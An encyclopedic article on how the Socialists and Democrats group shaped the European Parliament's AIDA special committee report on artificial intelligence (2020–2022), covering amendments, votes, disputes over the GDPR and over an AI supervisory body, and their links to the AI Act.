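# The Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, 2020–2022

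## The committee, the Socialist members and the path from draft to resolution

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament that worked from September 2020 to March 2022. Its main product was a report with non-binding recommendations on how the European Union should handle artificial intelligence up to 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party group (the EPP Group), drafted it. The centre-left Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (the S&D Group) was then the second-largest group in the Parliament. Its members objected to Voss's language on global competition and data protection, to the kind of body he wanted to supervise AI, and to his support for police use of facial recognition. They tabled amendments, negotiated, and voted for the result with a single abstention.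 During the same period, one of them, the Italian Brando Benifei, and AIDA's chair were also leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on artificial intelligence.

### What the committee could do

Most of the Parliament's committees are standing committees, each with its own field of policy. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, a standing committee examines it and proposes changes, and the Parliament then settles the final text with the Council, which represents the national governments. A special committee studies a question for a limited time, hears experts and makes recommendations, but it does not handle proposed laws. Voss (2021), in *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, found that arrangement too weak for digital policy. He asked for an ad hoc digital committee "with legislative powers" and, while none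 existed, divided the follow-up to his recommendations among named standing committees.

The Parliament set up AIDA by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* provided for 33 members and a term of 12 months, which in the event became 18. The committee had three tasks:

- to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, in fields from skills, employment and health to defence and e-government;
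- to investigate the challenges of deploying AI and "its contribution to business value and economic growth";
- to analyse the strategies of countries outside the EU.

The special committee then had to give the standing committees an evaluation setting out common EU objectives and the main steps towards them, including a roadmap. None of the three tasks mentions fundamental rights. A rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and leads the negotiations on it, could therefore make competitiveness the main focus and stay within the mandate. But Ponce Del Castillo, writing in Social Europe, recalled that many in the labour movement had expected AIDA to finally listen to workers, consumers and citizens, and complained of the influence of Big Tech.

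AIDA made its recommendations in an own-initiative report, which leads to a resolution stating the Parliament's political view. The Parliament's President forwards the resolution to the Council and the Commission, but neither has to act on it. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022) wrote in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* that such reports "only go as far as sending a political message". The message carries more weight when several large groups support it, which gave the S&D members some bargaining power.

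### The Socialist team

AIDA held its first meeting on 23 September 2020 and elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, as chair. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache elected chairman of European Parliament special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) lists two S&D vice-chairs, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland as first and Birgit Sippel of Germany as fourth. The other two vice-chairs came from the EPP Group. All five posts were uncontested, according to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Procès verbal, Réunion du 23 septembre 2020* (2020). The full members present from the S&D Group also included Benifei, Ibán García del Blanco, Sven Mikser, Dan Nica and Christel Schaldemose. The substitutes included Eva Kaili, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques and Adriana Maldonado López, whose names also appear on the later amendments.

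Two of these members had the main political roles. Benifei was the group negotiator on the report, which meant bargaining with the rapporteur on the group's behalf (the Parliament usually calls this role shadow rapporteur). García del Blanco was the group's spokesperson in the committee. Both titles come from *Artificial intelligence is worth nothing if it does not serve human beings*, a statement the S&D Group issued after the committee vote. In April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, the group's *No Big Brother in Europe!* had described García del Blanco as its AIDA coordinator.

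The group published its aims for the committee in November 2020. The S&D Group's *Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2020) has six headings. Ethics, fundamental rights and legal safeguards come first, followed by a "democratic and socially just approach", which largely concerns work and wages. Research, innovation and investment come fifth. But the group accepted that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China, "and not only for financial reasons". It argued that whoever led in AI would also decide which ethical standards applied to the technology.

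The committee spent much of its time on hearings, and the secretariat summarised each one in a working paper. Kumpula-Natri opened the hearing on data on 30 September 2021. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on AI and the Data Strategy* (2021) records that she compared the algorithm to an engine and data to its fuel. She wanted data at the centre of the EU's strategy, with trust, equity and values as guiding principles. She and Voss held similar views on the importance of data.

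The political groups could add their own statements to these papers. In the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI, Agriculture and Food Security’* (2021), the S&D Group welcomed AI as an aid to sustainable farming. It also warned that using AI on big, capital-intensive farms could speed up structural change in the countryside, and that the companies behind the technology might gain access to data on farmers' soil, crops and animals. The groups were solely responsible for their statements, which did not bind the committee or the Parliament.

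### From the draft to the compromise texts

Voss's draft is dated 2 November 2021. He described it as "an urgent call to action" and a roadmap for making the EU a global leader in AI. It presents six case studies that follow the committee's hearings: health, the Green Deal, external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy, and the labour market. It then assesses the EU's place in the global competition and makes policy recommendations. In Voss's account, the EU had already fallen behind and met none of the preconditions for making full use of AI, and others would set the standards if it did not. He regarded AI as a data-processing tool that could serve the good of society under the right rules, and he wanted to begin with its benefits "instead of focusing on threats". He wanted strict regulation only for high-risk applications. He also asked for faster law-making, better access to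 data, a completed digital single market, more money for research and skills, and attention to military and security questions.

Voss presented the draft to the committee on 9 November. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*, he told members that without action EU values risked being marginalised and European companies sidelined. He had cut many recommendations from the fourth chapter because the Parliament limits the length of such reports, and he announced that he would table them again as amendments. The official text was 37 pages long, but he put a 55-page version on his own website. The other groups therefore had to expect to negotiate over more text than the committee had formally received.

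Members had until noon on 16 December to table amendments, and they tabled more than 1,100. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) shows nine rewrites of paragraph 104, on who should supervise the application of AI laws. Voss himself signed one of the nine, with 16 EPP colleagues. He and mostly the same colleagues also proposed new paragraphs on the flaws he saw in the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, and on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

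There are too many amendments to vote on sensibly one by one, so the rapporteur and the group negotiators consider the amendments to each passage together and try to agree on a single wording, called a compromise amendment. If the committee adopts it, the competing amendments to that passage lapse without a vote.

When the committee debated the amendments on 13 January 2022, the groups disagreed on, among other things, how the future AI regulation should fit with the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*. They returned to the text on 10 February, forty days before the vote. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report debated* reported that the negotiators had by then finished only the first chapter and parts of the second. They had not yet reached the chapter with the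 recommendations. Voss told the meeting that the same issues kept causing trouble: data protection, the GDPR, AI-generated data, geopolitics, and whether to mention China by name. Benifei welcomed the improvements to the first chapter but said that a lot of work remained on issues that mattered to his group.

The negotiators finished in time, and on the morning of 22 March the committee adopted all the compromise amendments. Every amendment they covered lapsed, according to the minutes (European Parliament, *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022*, 2022). This makes the S&D members' influence harder to trace, because no roll call shows which of their amendments the committee accepted or rejected on the passages settled by compromise. Comparing the draft, the amendments and the final text shows what became of a proposal, but not what the negotiators gave in exchange for it.

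### Amendments by members and positions of the group

The signatures raise a second difficulty. Damian Boeselager tabled his amendments to paragraph 104 "on behalf of the Greens/EFA Group", and Pernando Barrena Arza and Emmanuel Maurel did the same for The Left. The Left also used the formula for the very first amendment to the draft, in the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021). The S&D members used no such formula in this part of the text. They signed as individuals, in groups that changed from one amendment to the next:

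| Amendment | S&D members who signed |
|---|---|
| 826 | García del Blanco, Kumpula-Natri, Maldonado López, Leitão-Marques, Mikser |
| 832 | Benifei, Kaili, Kumpula-Natri, Maldonado López, Leitão-Marques, Schaldemose, Mikser, Hristov |
| 833 | Kaili, Mikser, Kumpula-Natri, Hristov, Leitão-Marques |
| 835 | Kaili, Kumpula-Natri, Hristov, Mikser, Leitão-Marques |
| 836 | García del Blanco, Kumpula-Natri, Maldonado López, Leitão-Marques, Kaili, Mikser |

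Amendments 826, 832 and 833 are rival versions of the same paragraph, and they differ on the main question, what kind of body should do the supervising. Kumpula-Natri, Leitão-Marques and Mikser nevertheless signed all five amendments. Benifei signed only 832, and García del Blanco only 826 and 836. A signature may mean only that a member thought the text worth discussing. In Renew, Andrus Ansip and Stéphane Séjourné likewise signed one version with a strong preference for a board over an agency and another without that preference.

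An S&D amendment is therefore better evidence of what its signatories were prepared to propose than of what the group wanted. Evidence of the group's own position comes from the November 2020 priorities, its public statements, Benifei's statements as its negotiator, and its votes.

### The votes

The committee approved the amended report on the afternoon of 22 March by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. All six S&D members who voted were in favour: Benifei, García del Blanco, Kumpula-Natri, Mikser, Nica and Schaldemose. AIDA's mandate ended the next day.

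The plenary debate took place in Strasbourg on the morning of 3 May. According to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022), Benifei spoke for the S&D Group, and García del Blanco, Kumpula-Natri, Schaldemose and Leitão-Marques also spoke. That afternoon the Parliament adopted the resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The plenary figures below come from HowTheyVote.eu's roll-call breakdown, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, and the committee figures come from the minutes of 22 March.

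| Group | Committee: for / against / abstaining | Plenary: for / against / abstaining | Plenary: did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 / 0 / 0 | 155 / 0 / 0 | 22 |
| S&D | 6 / 0 / 0 | 132 / 0 / 1 | 12 |
| Renew | 5 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 1 / 0 | 6 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 2 | 6 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0 / 0 / 3 | 22 / 2 / 34 | 7 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 51 | 10 |
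| The Left | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 26 / 8 | 5 |
| Non-attached | 2 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 5 / 6 | 6 |

The report would still have passed, by 19 to 8 in committee and by 363 to 167 in plenary, if every S&D member present had voted against it and everyone else had voted as they did. Voss needed the Socialists only if the report was to pass as the view of the Parliament as a whole. Most members of the two groups to the right of his own abstained even on the version he had negotiated.

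### The AI Act and the quarrel over linking the files

The Commission had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, seven months after AIDA's first meeting. Two standing committees jointly led the Parliament's work on it. Benifei was rapporteur for the Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Tudorache for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. Voss was rapporteur for the opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs, which made proposals for the lead committees to consider. When the plenary adopted the AIDA resolution, the lead committees planned to vote jointly on the Act in late September 2022, according to a Parliament press release republished by IEU Monitoring (2022). They did not vote until May 2023. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, reached a deal with the Council in December and approved the final law in March 2024. In a statement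 on that last vote, published in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the S&D side took credit for safeguarding fundamental rights despite pressure from industry and some member states.

AIDA's rapporteur, S&D negotiator and chair were also all working on the AI Act, which raised several of the same questions. Bertuzzi reported an accusation from within the Parliament, without naming its source, that Voss was trying to link the two files. Such a link would matter because wording that the Parliament had endorsed in a resolution in spring 2022 would be a useful argument in the negotiations on the Act a few months later. According to Bertuzzi, Voss kept his text on the risk-based approach, regulatory sandboxes and AI in law enforcement, while facial recognition stayed out.

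The AIDA report had some link to the AI Act from the start, since the committee's mandate was to advise the standing committees. Parliament said in its press release that the report would feed into work on the AI Act, and Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator in AIDA, called it crucial to carry the report's main points over into the law. Parliamentary officials cited by Bertuzzi warned against overstating the connection and expected the negotiations over the regulation to be much tougher.

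## The dispute over global competition and data protection

Voss centred his draft on a technology race that Europe was losing, and he named the GDPR as one of the reasons. According to Bertuzzi (2022), progressive groups criticised this narrative as too focused on international competition, in which the EU seemed bound to fall behind. The S&D Group had accepted in 2020 that Europe needed to catch up with the United States and China, so in their amendments its members opposed the language of national survival and the use of the gap as an argument against data protection rules, rather than denying the gap itself.

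### Voss's case

In the opening paragraphs, Voss wrote that the digital revolution had set off a "global tech race" that could shift power away from the Western world. He said that authoritarian states were using digital tools to manipulate democratic societies and that companies from outside Europe were taking its best ideas, talent and firms. He also argued, in a point aimed at the left as much as at business, that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depended on its ability to compete. He therefore called the race a "fight for survival" and warned that without swift action the EU would "end up becoming a digital colony of China, the US and other states".

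He gave most of his evidence in the third chapter, which compares the EU with the two leaders:

| Measure in Voss's draft | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI (EU figure for 2018) | €31bn | €21bn | €3.4bn |
| Venture capital and private equity | €12.3bn | €4.8bn | €1.2bn |
| Annual public investment in AI | €5.1bn | up to €6.8bn | €1bn |
| Research spending by software and computer services firms, 2019 | €100bn | €20bn | €12.5bn |
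| Companies among the 100 leading AI firms | vast majority | 3 | 4 |
| Share of AI start-ups | 40% | 11% | 22% |

Voss concluded that the EU was behind both countries "in virtually every category" and "currently on the losing side". The investment figures support this conclusion, but the last two rows do not, since the EU had slightly more leading AI companies than China and twice its share of start-ups. He acknowledged that private investment in the EU was rising strongly, that EU public funding for AI research had grown by 70 per cent between 2017 and 2020, and that the EU was ahead on regulation.

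China also worried him for political reasons. He noted that Chinese nationals led the three largest international standard-setting organisations, and that China had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries through its Belt and Road Initiative. Some of the standards China promoted, especially on state surveillance, conflicted with EU values. If they spread, European companies would have to design products to meet rules that Europeans had not chosen.

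### Why he blamed the GDPR

Modern AI systems learn from large amounts of data. Agence Europe reported that in the January 2022 debate, Voss asked the committee to pay particular attention to this point. Two GDPR principles limit the personal data available for this. Purpose limitation means that an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another. Data minimisation means that it may process only the data it needs for that purpose. AI developers often want to collect data widely and reuse data from elsewhere.

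Voss made four such complaints in the official draft. He wrote that in health, the GDPR's time and purpose limits, its consent requirements and differing national interpretations delayed discoveries and burdened researchers. He also wrote that autonomous AI systems conflicted with the duty to inform people about how their data is used, and that "overly strict data protection provisions" could leave developers with too little training data, making their systems more biased. His fourth complaint was that EU developers struggled with strict rules that their American and Chinese competitors did not face.

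Voss proposed his remedy only in the longer version on his website, where he called for "a limited revision of the GDPR" that would rewrite or reinterpret several of its central principles, including purpose limitation, data minimisation and informed consent. He wanted to replace data minimisation with "data sovereignty", under which users would decide for themselves how others could use their data. This would be a large change, because minimisation binds a company even when the user has agreed to the processing, whereas under data sovereignty much more would depend on what users agreed to. He also wanted the law to make clear that data protection is not an absolute right, and that authorities must balance it against others, such as the right to security and the freedom to conduct a business.

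The longer version also helps his opponents, because in it Voss accepted that anonymisation could not fully protect privacy. He noted that AI systems had re-identified people in experiments, and he proposed more research on ways to train systems without exposing personal data, including the use of synthetic data.

In Amendment 837, Voss and 14 EPP colleagues argued instead that the EU should learn from "GDPR flaws such as its low-compliance rate", though they gave no figure for compliance. They said courts and regulators that step in only after a breach would barely address the legal problems raised by new technologies. They cited the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than law, and recommended adding regulatory sandboxes, public-private partnerships, standards and certification. The amendment proposes no change to the GDPR itself, so a member could have supported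 its remedies while opposing the revision that Voss wanted.

### Paragraph 1

The first paragraph of the draft places the world on the verge of a "fourth industrial revolution", driven by data combined with powerful algorithms, after three earlier ones started by steam, electricity and computers. The European Parliament's first volume of amendments contains several proposals to rewrite this paragraph, including some in which the same S&D members took different approaches.

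Nine Socialists and Democrats, including Benifei, García del Blanco and Kumpula-Natri, signed amendment 37, which only adds a mention of exceptional computing resources alongside data and algorithms. Voss and his colleagues proposed almost the same addition in amendment 38.

Amendment 40 replaces Voss's opening and drops its reference to the industrial revolution. Damian Boeselager tabled it for the Greens, and Benifei and Kumpula-Natri signed it, although they had also signed a text that accepted Voss's opening. In the new version, digital technologies are transforming economies, societies and international relations at great speed, and AI can bring very large benefits when people use it in the common interest. The digital transition must fully respect fundamental rights, and the technologies must serve humanity.

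The adopted resolution combines the two. It keeps Voss's fourth industrial revolution, following those of steam, electricity and computers, and adds computing capacity to data and algorithms. The paragraph ends with the demands from amendment 40 that the transition respect fundamental rights and that digital technologies serve humanity. It also mentions effects on the environment, which Renew members had proposed in amendment 36, and the unequal effects of change on different parts of society, from another Greens amendment that Benifei and Kumpula-Natri had signed.

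The S&D members cannot take sole credit for any of this, because the EPP had also asked for computing capacity and the more political addition came from a Greens text. But two S&D members signed that text, which is significant because one of them was the group's negotiator.

### The "digital colony" and the rest of the race

For the next five paragraphs, the main S&D amendments simply propose deletion. Nine members signed four of them and eight signed the other. They gave no written reasons. Benifei and Kumpula-Natri also supported Greens replacements for three of the same paragraphs, which gave them something to negotiate with if deletion failed. It did fail, in the sense that all five paragraphs survived in some form:

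| Paragraph | Voss's draft | Adopted resolution | Closest amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A tech race and a power shift away from the West | Global competition that could affect countries' geopolitical status | Greens with Benifei and Kumpula-Natri (47), Renew (48) |
| 3 | Europe has fallen behind, and its living standards are at risk | Europe invests far less than the US or China but remains fairly competitive in research | Greens with Benifei and Kumpula-Natri (55) |
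| 4 | Authoritarian states use digital tools to manipulate | Some companies do so as well | S&D (64) |
| 5 | The EU fails to commercialise its inventions, and welfare depends on competing | A few mostly American platforms dominate digital markets | Greens with Benifei and Kumpula-Natri (74) |
| 6 | A fight for survival and a "digital colony" | The EU may have to follow rules and standards set by others | Renew (82) |

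Amendment 64 is the clearest S&D contribution in the table. Kaili, Kumpula-Natri, Hristov, Mikser and Leitão-Marques added companies to Voss's sentence about authoritarian states. In amendment 70, the same five described digital tools as instruments that companies and platforms use to manipulate consumers. This changed the argument of the opening, where Voss had presented powerful foreign technology companies mainly as competitors that Europe had failed to match. The adopted text also treats their power as a problem in itself, which makes European competition law part of the answer.

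By December 2021, few members defended the phrase "digital colony". The S&D members and the Greens wanted to delete the paragraph containing it, while Renew and The Left offered versions without the phrase. Even Voss and his EPP colleagues changed it, in amendment 84, to say that the EU would end up at the mercy of China, the United States and other states. Sabrina Pignedoli, a non-attached Italian member, proposed the only rewrite that kept the phrase. She wanted to call the race a priority instead of a fight for survival, and the adopted text describes global competition as a priority for the EU. Early criticism from progressive groups may have led Voss to soften his language, but by the time negotiations began, the S&D members did not need to persuade him on this point.

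References to China were harder to settle. In amendment 92, ten S&D members proposed deleting a comparison between AI's expected contribution to the world economy and China's gross domestic product. Two other S&D amendments, 93 and 94, kept the comparison and cut only Voss's description of data as a "fifth element" after air, earth, water and fire. Both also repeated the draft's mistaken figure of €11 billion for AI's contribution by 2030, which Voss's side corrected to €11 trillion. The signatories of amendment 92 preferred an estimate of €2.2 trillion, while The Left preferred €15.7 trillion. The adopted resolution uses the €11 trillion figure and omits the comparison with China's economy.

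The report still named China. The European Parliament's summary of the resolution describes the EU as lagging behind, especially compared with China and the United States, and warns that undemocratic actors may set future technological standards without enough EU input. The adopted version treats this as a risk to political stability and economic competitiveness, whereas Voss had called it an existential threat to democracy and prosperity. It also aims for the EU to be a global standard-setter, rather than a global leader in AI as Voss had wanted.

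### The amendments on data protection

The S&D members were firmer about the GDPR. Ten of them signed amendment 254, which deletes Voss's paragraph on the GDPR's supposed harm to health research. They were the nine who had signed most of the earlier deletions and Birgit Sippel, the Parliament's rapporteur on the proposed ePrivacy Regulation. Voss had criticised that proposal in his longer version for concentrating on consent and data minimisation. Renew members, including Andrus Ansip and Sophia in 't Veld, tabled an identical deletion as amendment 253, so the objection extended well beyond the left.

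A smaller amendment concerns the treaty articles listed at the top of the draft. Voss had left out Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Nine S&D members proposed adding it in amendment 2, as did The Left in amendment 1. The adopted resolution includes it.

The S&D members did not reject Voss's view that AI needs data. In the health chapter, they left in place his statement that AI depends on large amounts of personal data and on sharing it. Hristov and four colleagues wanted to connect high-performance computers to the planned European health data space, to give researchers large, high-quality datasets for work on rare diseases and children's illnesses. The S&D members disagreed with Voss about what would make patients willing to share their data. He wanted to combat mistrust by informing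 people about the benefits of AI, while Kaili and others asked for binding standards and for real rights and remedies for people affected by AI systems. Benifei's version warned that insurers could use the same health data to charge some customers more.

These are reasonable replies to the claim that people distrust medical AI because they do not understand it. They address less well Voss's complaint about inconsistent national interpretations of the GDPR, which could delay a research project even when patients were willing to take part. Deleting the paragraph removed the attack on the GDPR but did not solve this problem for researchers.

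### What remained in dispute in February 2022

By the committee debate of 10 February, the negotiators had completed the first chapter, which contained most of the language about a global AI race, but Voss still listed the GDPR and the naming of China among the recurring disagreements. In *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report*, Mangin quoted him as saying that time was short and that the Liberals had made an effort to compromise.

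Benifei welcomed the progress but thought much work remained, and asked the committee to keep a human-centred approach. Pernando Barrena of The Left also thought the safeguards for democracy were incomplete, while Geert Bourgeois of the European Conservatives and Reformists warned against overburdening small companies. Voss therefore also faced pressure from his right, where any concession on the GDPR could lose him support.

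The final text does not call for revising the GDPR. It calls for uniform application of the existing law and better-equipped data protection authorities, both of which Voss had also wanted. It drops his proposals to replace data minimisation and to write into the law that data protection is not an absolute right. It keeps his proposal for regulatory sandboxes, on which the Greens had tabled a very similar paragraph.

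Voss also kept much of his diagnosis. Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee* described the text the committee approved in March as a roadmap to 2030 for closing the EU's gap while protecting fundamental rights and democracies. The S&D members had accepted from the start that the gap existed, so this was a small concession. Preventing the GDPR from being reopened was a more valuable result for them. They owed it partly to Renew, because the S&D, the Greens and The Left had no majority in the committee without its members.

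### Data and innovation in the AI Act

The S&D members took a similar position on the AI Act, but there they had to write rules that companies and authorities could apply. The Act leaves the GDPR in force. It also makes limited exceptions for developers, some of which address problems Voss had raised.

The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data will not do. Voss had argued that strict data protection could itself produce biased systems. The exception allows for that possibility, but it covers only this purpose and carries conditions, including limits on access and a duty to delete the data afterwards.

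Another exception applies in regulatory sandboxes, where developers supervised by a regulator may reuse personal data collected for a different purpose. They must be building a system in the public interest, for example in health or environmental protection, and be unable to do so with anonymised or synthetic data. This relaxes the principle of purpose limitation. The Commission had proposed making sandboxes optional for member states. The Parliament, with Benifei as co-rapporteur, wanted to require at least one in each state, and the final law included this requirement.

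Benifei's side therefore adopted one of the main remedies in amendment 837 without accepting Voss's plan for the GDPR. The sandbox exception applies only to developers in a sandbox, who have to show why they need the data, and a regulator can stop their projects. A general revision of data minimisation or purpose limitation would have applied to every company that processes personal data, whether or not it was developing AI.

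### The Digital Omnibus

The argument over revising the GDPR resumed in November 2025, when a draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus leaked. The Commission presented the Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, as simplification. The S&D Group wrote a letter opposing the leaked draft. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. Henna Virkkunen, who had signed amendment 837 as an EPP member of AIDA, was by then the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital policy.

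Three of the proposed changes matter particularly to AI developers:

- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using personal data to develop and operate AI. They would not need consent unless another law required it, but they would have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned and let them object.
- Developers who had tried to keep sensitive data out of a training set would be allowed some that remained, if removing it took disproportionate effort and they protected it from disclosure.
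- Data would not count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could do so.

The Commission did not go as far as Voss had wanted in 2021. Its proposal keeps data minimisation in the law and lists it among the safeguards for training AI. But the changes would further his main aim of making the GDPR easier to reconcile with systems that learn from large datasets. The third change could also have wider effects than any of the AI Act's exceptions, because the GDPR does not protect data outside its definition of personal data.

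The leaked draft would also have narrowed the definition of sensitive data, but the Commission left that change out of its proposal. Other political groups and privacy organisations had also protested, so the S&D letter was at most one of several causes. The group wrote the letter before the Parliament began examining the proposal, and it shows only what the Socialists thought of the leaked text. The revision of the AI Act went forward in a separate proposal. The two rapporteurs' draft on that proposal covered only the points they could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*.

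## The dispute over who should supervise AI

In paragraph 104 of his draft, Voss asked for an "adequately resourced mechanism" to supervise how the future AI laws would work and to keep enforcement uniform across the EU. He preferred a European AI Board to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". In the AI Act, the Commission had already proposed a board made up mainly of national authorities. Voss wanted to add the EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, a consumer advisory group, three standard-setting organisations and the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had finished advising the Commission in 2020.

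### What a board and an agency can do

A board's members already work for other authorities. They meet, share information and agree on advice, while national regulators keep the power to investigate and fine companies. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission would have chaired the AI Board and given it administrative support. An agency, by contrast, is a separate legal body with its own director, budget and permanent staff. Member states usually keep some influence over it through seats on its management board.

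The choice between them does not determine how much power the supervisor has. EU law can limit an agency to giving advice. It also lets the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of national regulators, issue binding decisions when those regulators disagree about a GDPR case.

Voss objected to an agency because of its cost but gave no estimate in the paragraph. García del Blanco and four S&D colleagues replied in amendment 826 that an agency would be the most cost-effective solution, but they gave no figure either. They argued that applying AI laws was complex and required expertise from several disciplines. A central staff could save 27 countries from competing for the same specialists, but only if national authorities used its work instead of repeating it.

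Amendment 826 was also the only one of the nine rewrites of paragraph 104 to specify an "independent" mechanism. Voss's board would have included standard-setting organisations, in which industry has a large role. In amendment 829, he and his EPP colleagues added business, research and civil society organisations, without voting rights. Renew members added private-sector representatives in amendment 830 without that restriction. A board needs companies' technical knowledge when it writes guidance, but companies should have less say when it supervises them.

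Voss complained that national authorities interpreted the GDPR differently, yet he wanted to build the supervision of AI around them too, which gave his opponents an argument. In amendment 836, García del Blanco and five colleagues called an agency the best way to avoid fragmentation. A board can reduce differences by agreeing on common guidance, but it can do little about a government that appoints its regulator late or gives it too few staff.

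### Nine versions of one paragraph

The amendments that the European Parliament published in December 2021 divide the groups in unexpected ways:

| Amendment | Tabled by | Body | Voss's preference for a board over an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 826 | García del Blanco and four S&D colleagues | European Agency for AI | Reversed |
| 827 | Greens | A "mechanism" of no particular kind | Deleted |
| 828 | Ernő Schaller-Baross and Edina Tóth, non-attached | AI Board | Deleted |
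| 829 | Voss and 16 EPP colleagues | AI Board | Kept |
| 830 | Six Renew members | AI Board | Strengthened |
| 831 | Tudorache and two Renew colleagues | AI Board | Deleted |
| 832 | Benifei and seven S&D colleagues | An unnamed "body" | Deleted |
| 833 | Kaili and four S&D colleagues | AI Board | Deleted |
| 834 | The Left | AI Board | Kept |

The Left's only change was to remove the High-Level Expert Group from the board, and it even kept the word "costly". The Greens cut everything after the request for an adequately resourced mechanism. Tudorache accepted the Commission's proposed board and did not criticise the idea of an agency. Only S&D members asked for an agency, and The Left and the EPP were among its declared opponents.

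The agency in amendment 826 would mostly have coordinated and advised. It would have guided national authorities, reviewed their incident reports every year, issued technical guidance and given special support to small companies and start-ups. Amendment 836 added guidance on risk assessment, certificates of compliance, a centre of expertise and work to promote the EU's approach abroad. García del Blanco and his colleagues did not ask in either text for the agency to investigate or fine companies.

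Kaili and four colleagues described a much more powerful body in amendment 835, although they only asked the Commission and the member states to "consider" creating it. The agency would:

- classify types of algorithm and their uses by the harm they could do to citizens;
- investigate suspected violations of rights, in single decisions and in statistical patterns such as discriminatory bias;
- audit impact assessments, and approve or reject the use of algorithms in sensitive areas such as private health care;
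- advise other regulators, and give people who did not know the legal procedures a contact point for liability claims.

An investigation could start from a complaint or from evidence supplied by whistle-blowers, journalists or researchers. Companies could submit their assessments confidentially to protect trade secrets. The signatories seem to have copied part of this list from an earlier document, because it mentions a process "we proposed for the public sector" that the amendment does not contain.

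Benifei and his colleagues were more cautious in amendment 832. They kept Voss's request for resources and his long list of members, but dropped the preference for a board and referred only to "this body". Supporters of a board and supporters of an agency could both accept this wording. Kaili signed 832 as well as 833, 835 and 836, so she supported an unnamed body, a board and two versions of an agency.

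Some of these positions were compatible. A board could have started work while the Commission considered an agency, and amendments 835 and 836 proposed additional paragraphs, so the committee could have adopted them alongside a new paragraph 104. But amendments 826 and 833 were alternatives, and three members signed both. The S&D members had probably not agreed on a position by the deadline for amendments, which made it harder for Benifei to insist on an agency in the negotiations.

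### The adopted wording

The negotiators left the question open. Paragraph 127 of the committee's final report calls for "consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement of AI-related legislation" and mentions neither a board nor an agency. Most of this wording matches the opening of Renew's amendment 830, but "AI-related legislation" comes from Benifei's amendment 832.

The S&D members removed Voss's preference with help from the Greens and Tudorache, but they did not get an agency. They also lost the call for an adequately resourced mechanism, which was in Voss's draft and seven of the nine rewrites but is not in paragraph 127. Elsewhere, the resolution does ask for better-equipped data protection authorities and much more money for competition authorities.

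The next two paragraphs deal with methods of supervision. Paragraph 128 recommends forums in which public bodies consult companies and other interested parties, an idea from the Greens' amendment 840. Paragraph 129 revises Voss's amendment 837, which had played down enforcement after a breach. The adopted text pays special attention to making such enforcement effective, alongside earlier checks and regulatory sandboxes.

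Benifei and Tudorache were about to negotiate the same question in the AI Act. It helped them that the resolution did not address institutions, because Voss could not cite it as evidence that the Parliament had already rejected an agency.

### From the 2020 ethics report to the AI Act

García del Blanco wanted an agency before AIDA existed. In 2020 he was rapporteur for Parliament's report on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies, which asked the Commission to propose a law. His draft included a European Agency for AI to coordinate national supervisors. The resolution Parliament adopted that October was less specific and left coordination to the Commission or other EU bodies that might take on the task. It kept his proposal for a European certificate of ethical compliance, and certification is also among the agency's tasks in amendment 836.

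S&D members returned to the agency idea in March 2022, in their amendments to the opinion on the AI Act that Voss was drafting for the Committee on Legal Affairs. By then the two committees leading on the Act were responsible for the main decisions. According to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*, the Commission had put national authorities in charge, with the AI Board coordinating them. Benifei and Tudorache proposed replacing the board with an AI Office to streamline enforcement and settle disputes over which authority should handle cross-border cases.

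The Parliament included an AI Office in its negotiating position of June 2023. It would have been an independent EU body with legal personality, a secretariat and an executive director. Each national supervisor would have had a vote on its management board, while the Commission would have had a seat but no vote. National authorities would still have done most of the enforcement, with the office advising them and coordinating joint investigations. The office was close to the agency proposed in amendment 826. García del Blanco had not found a majority for that agency in AIDA, but Benifei obtained one for the office.

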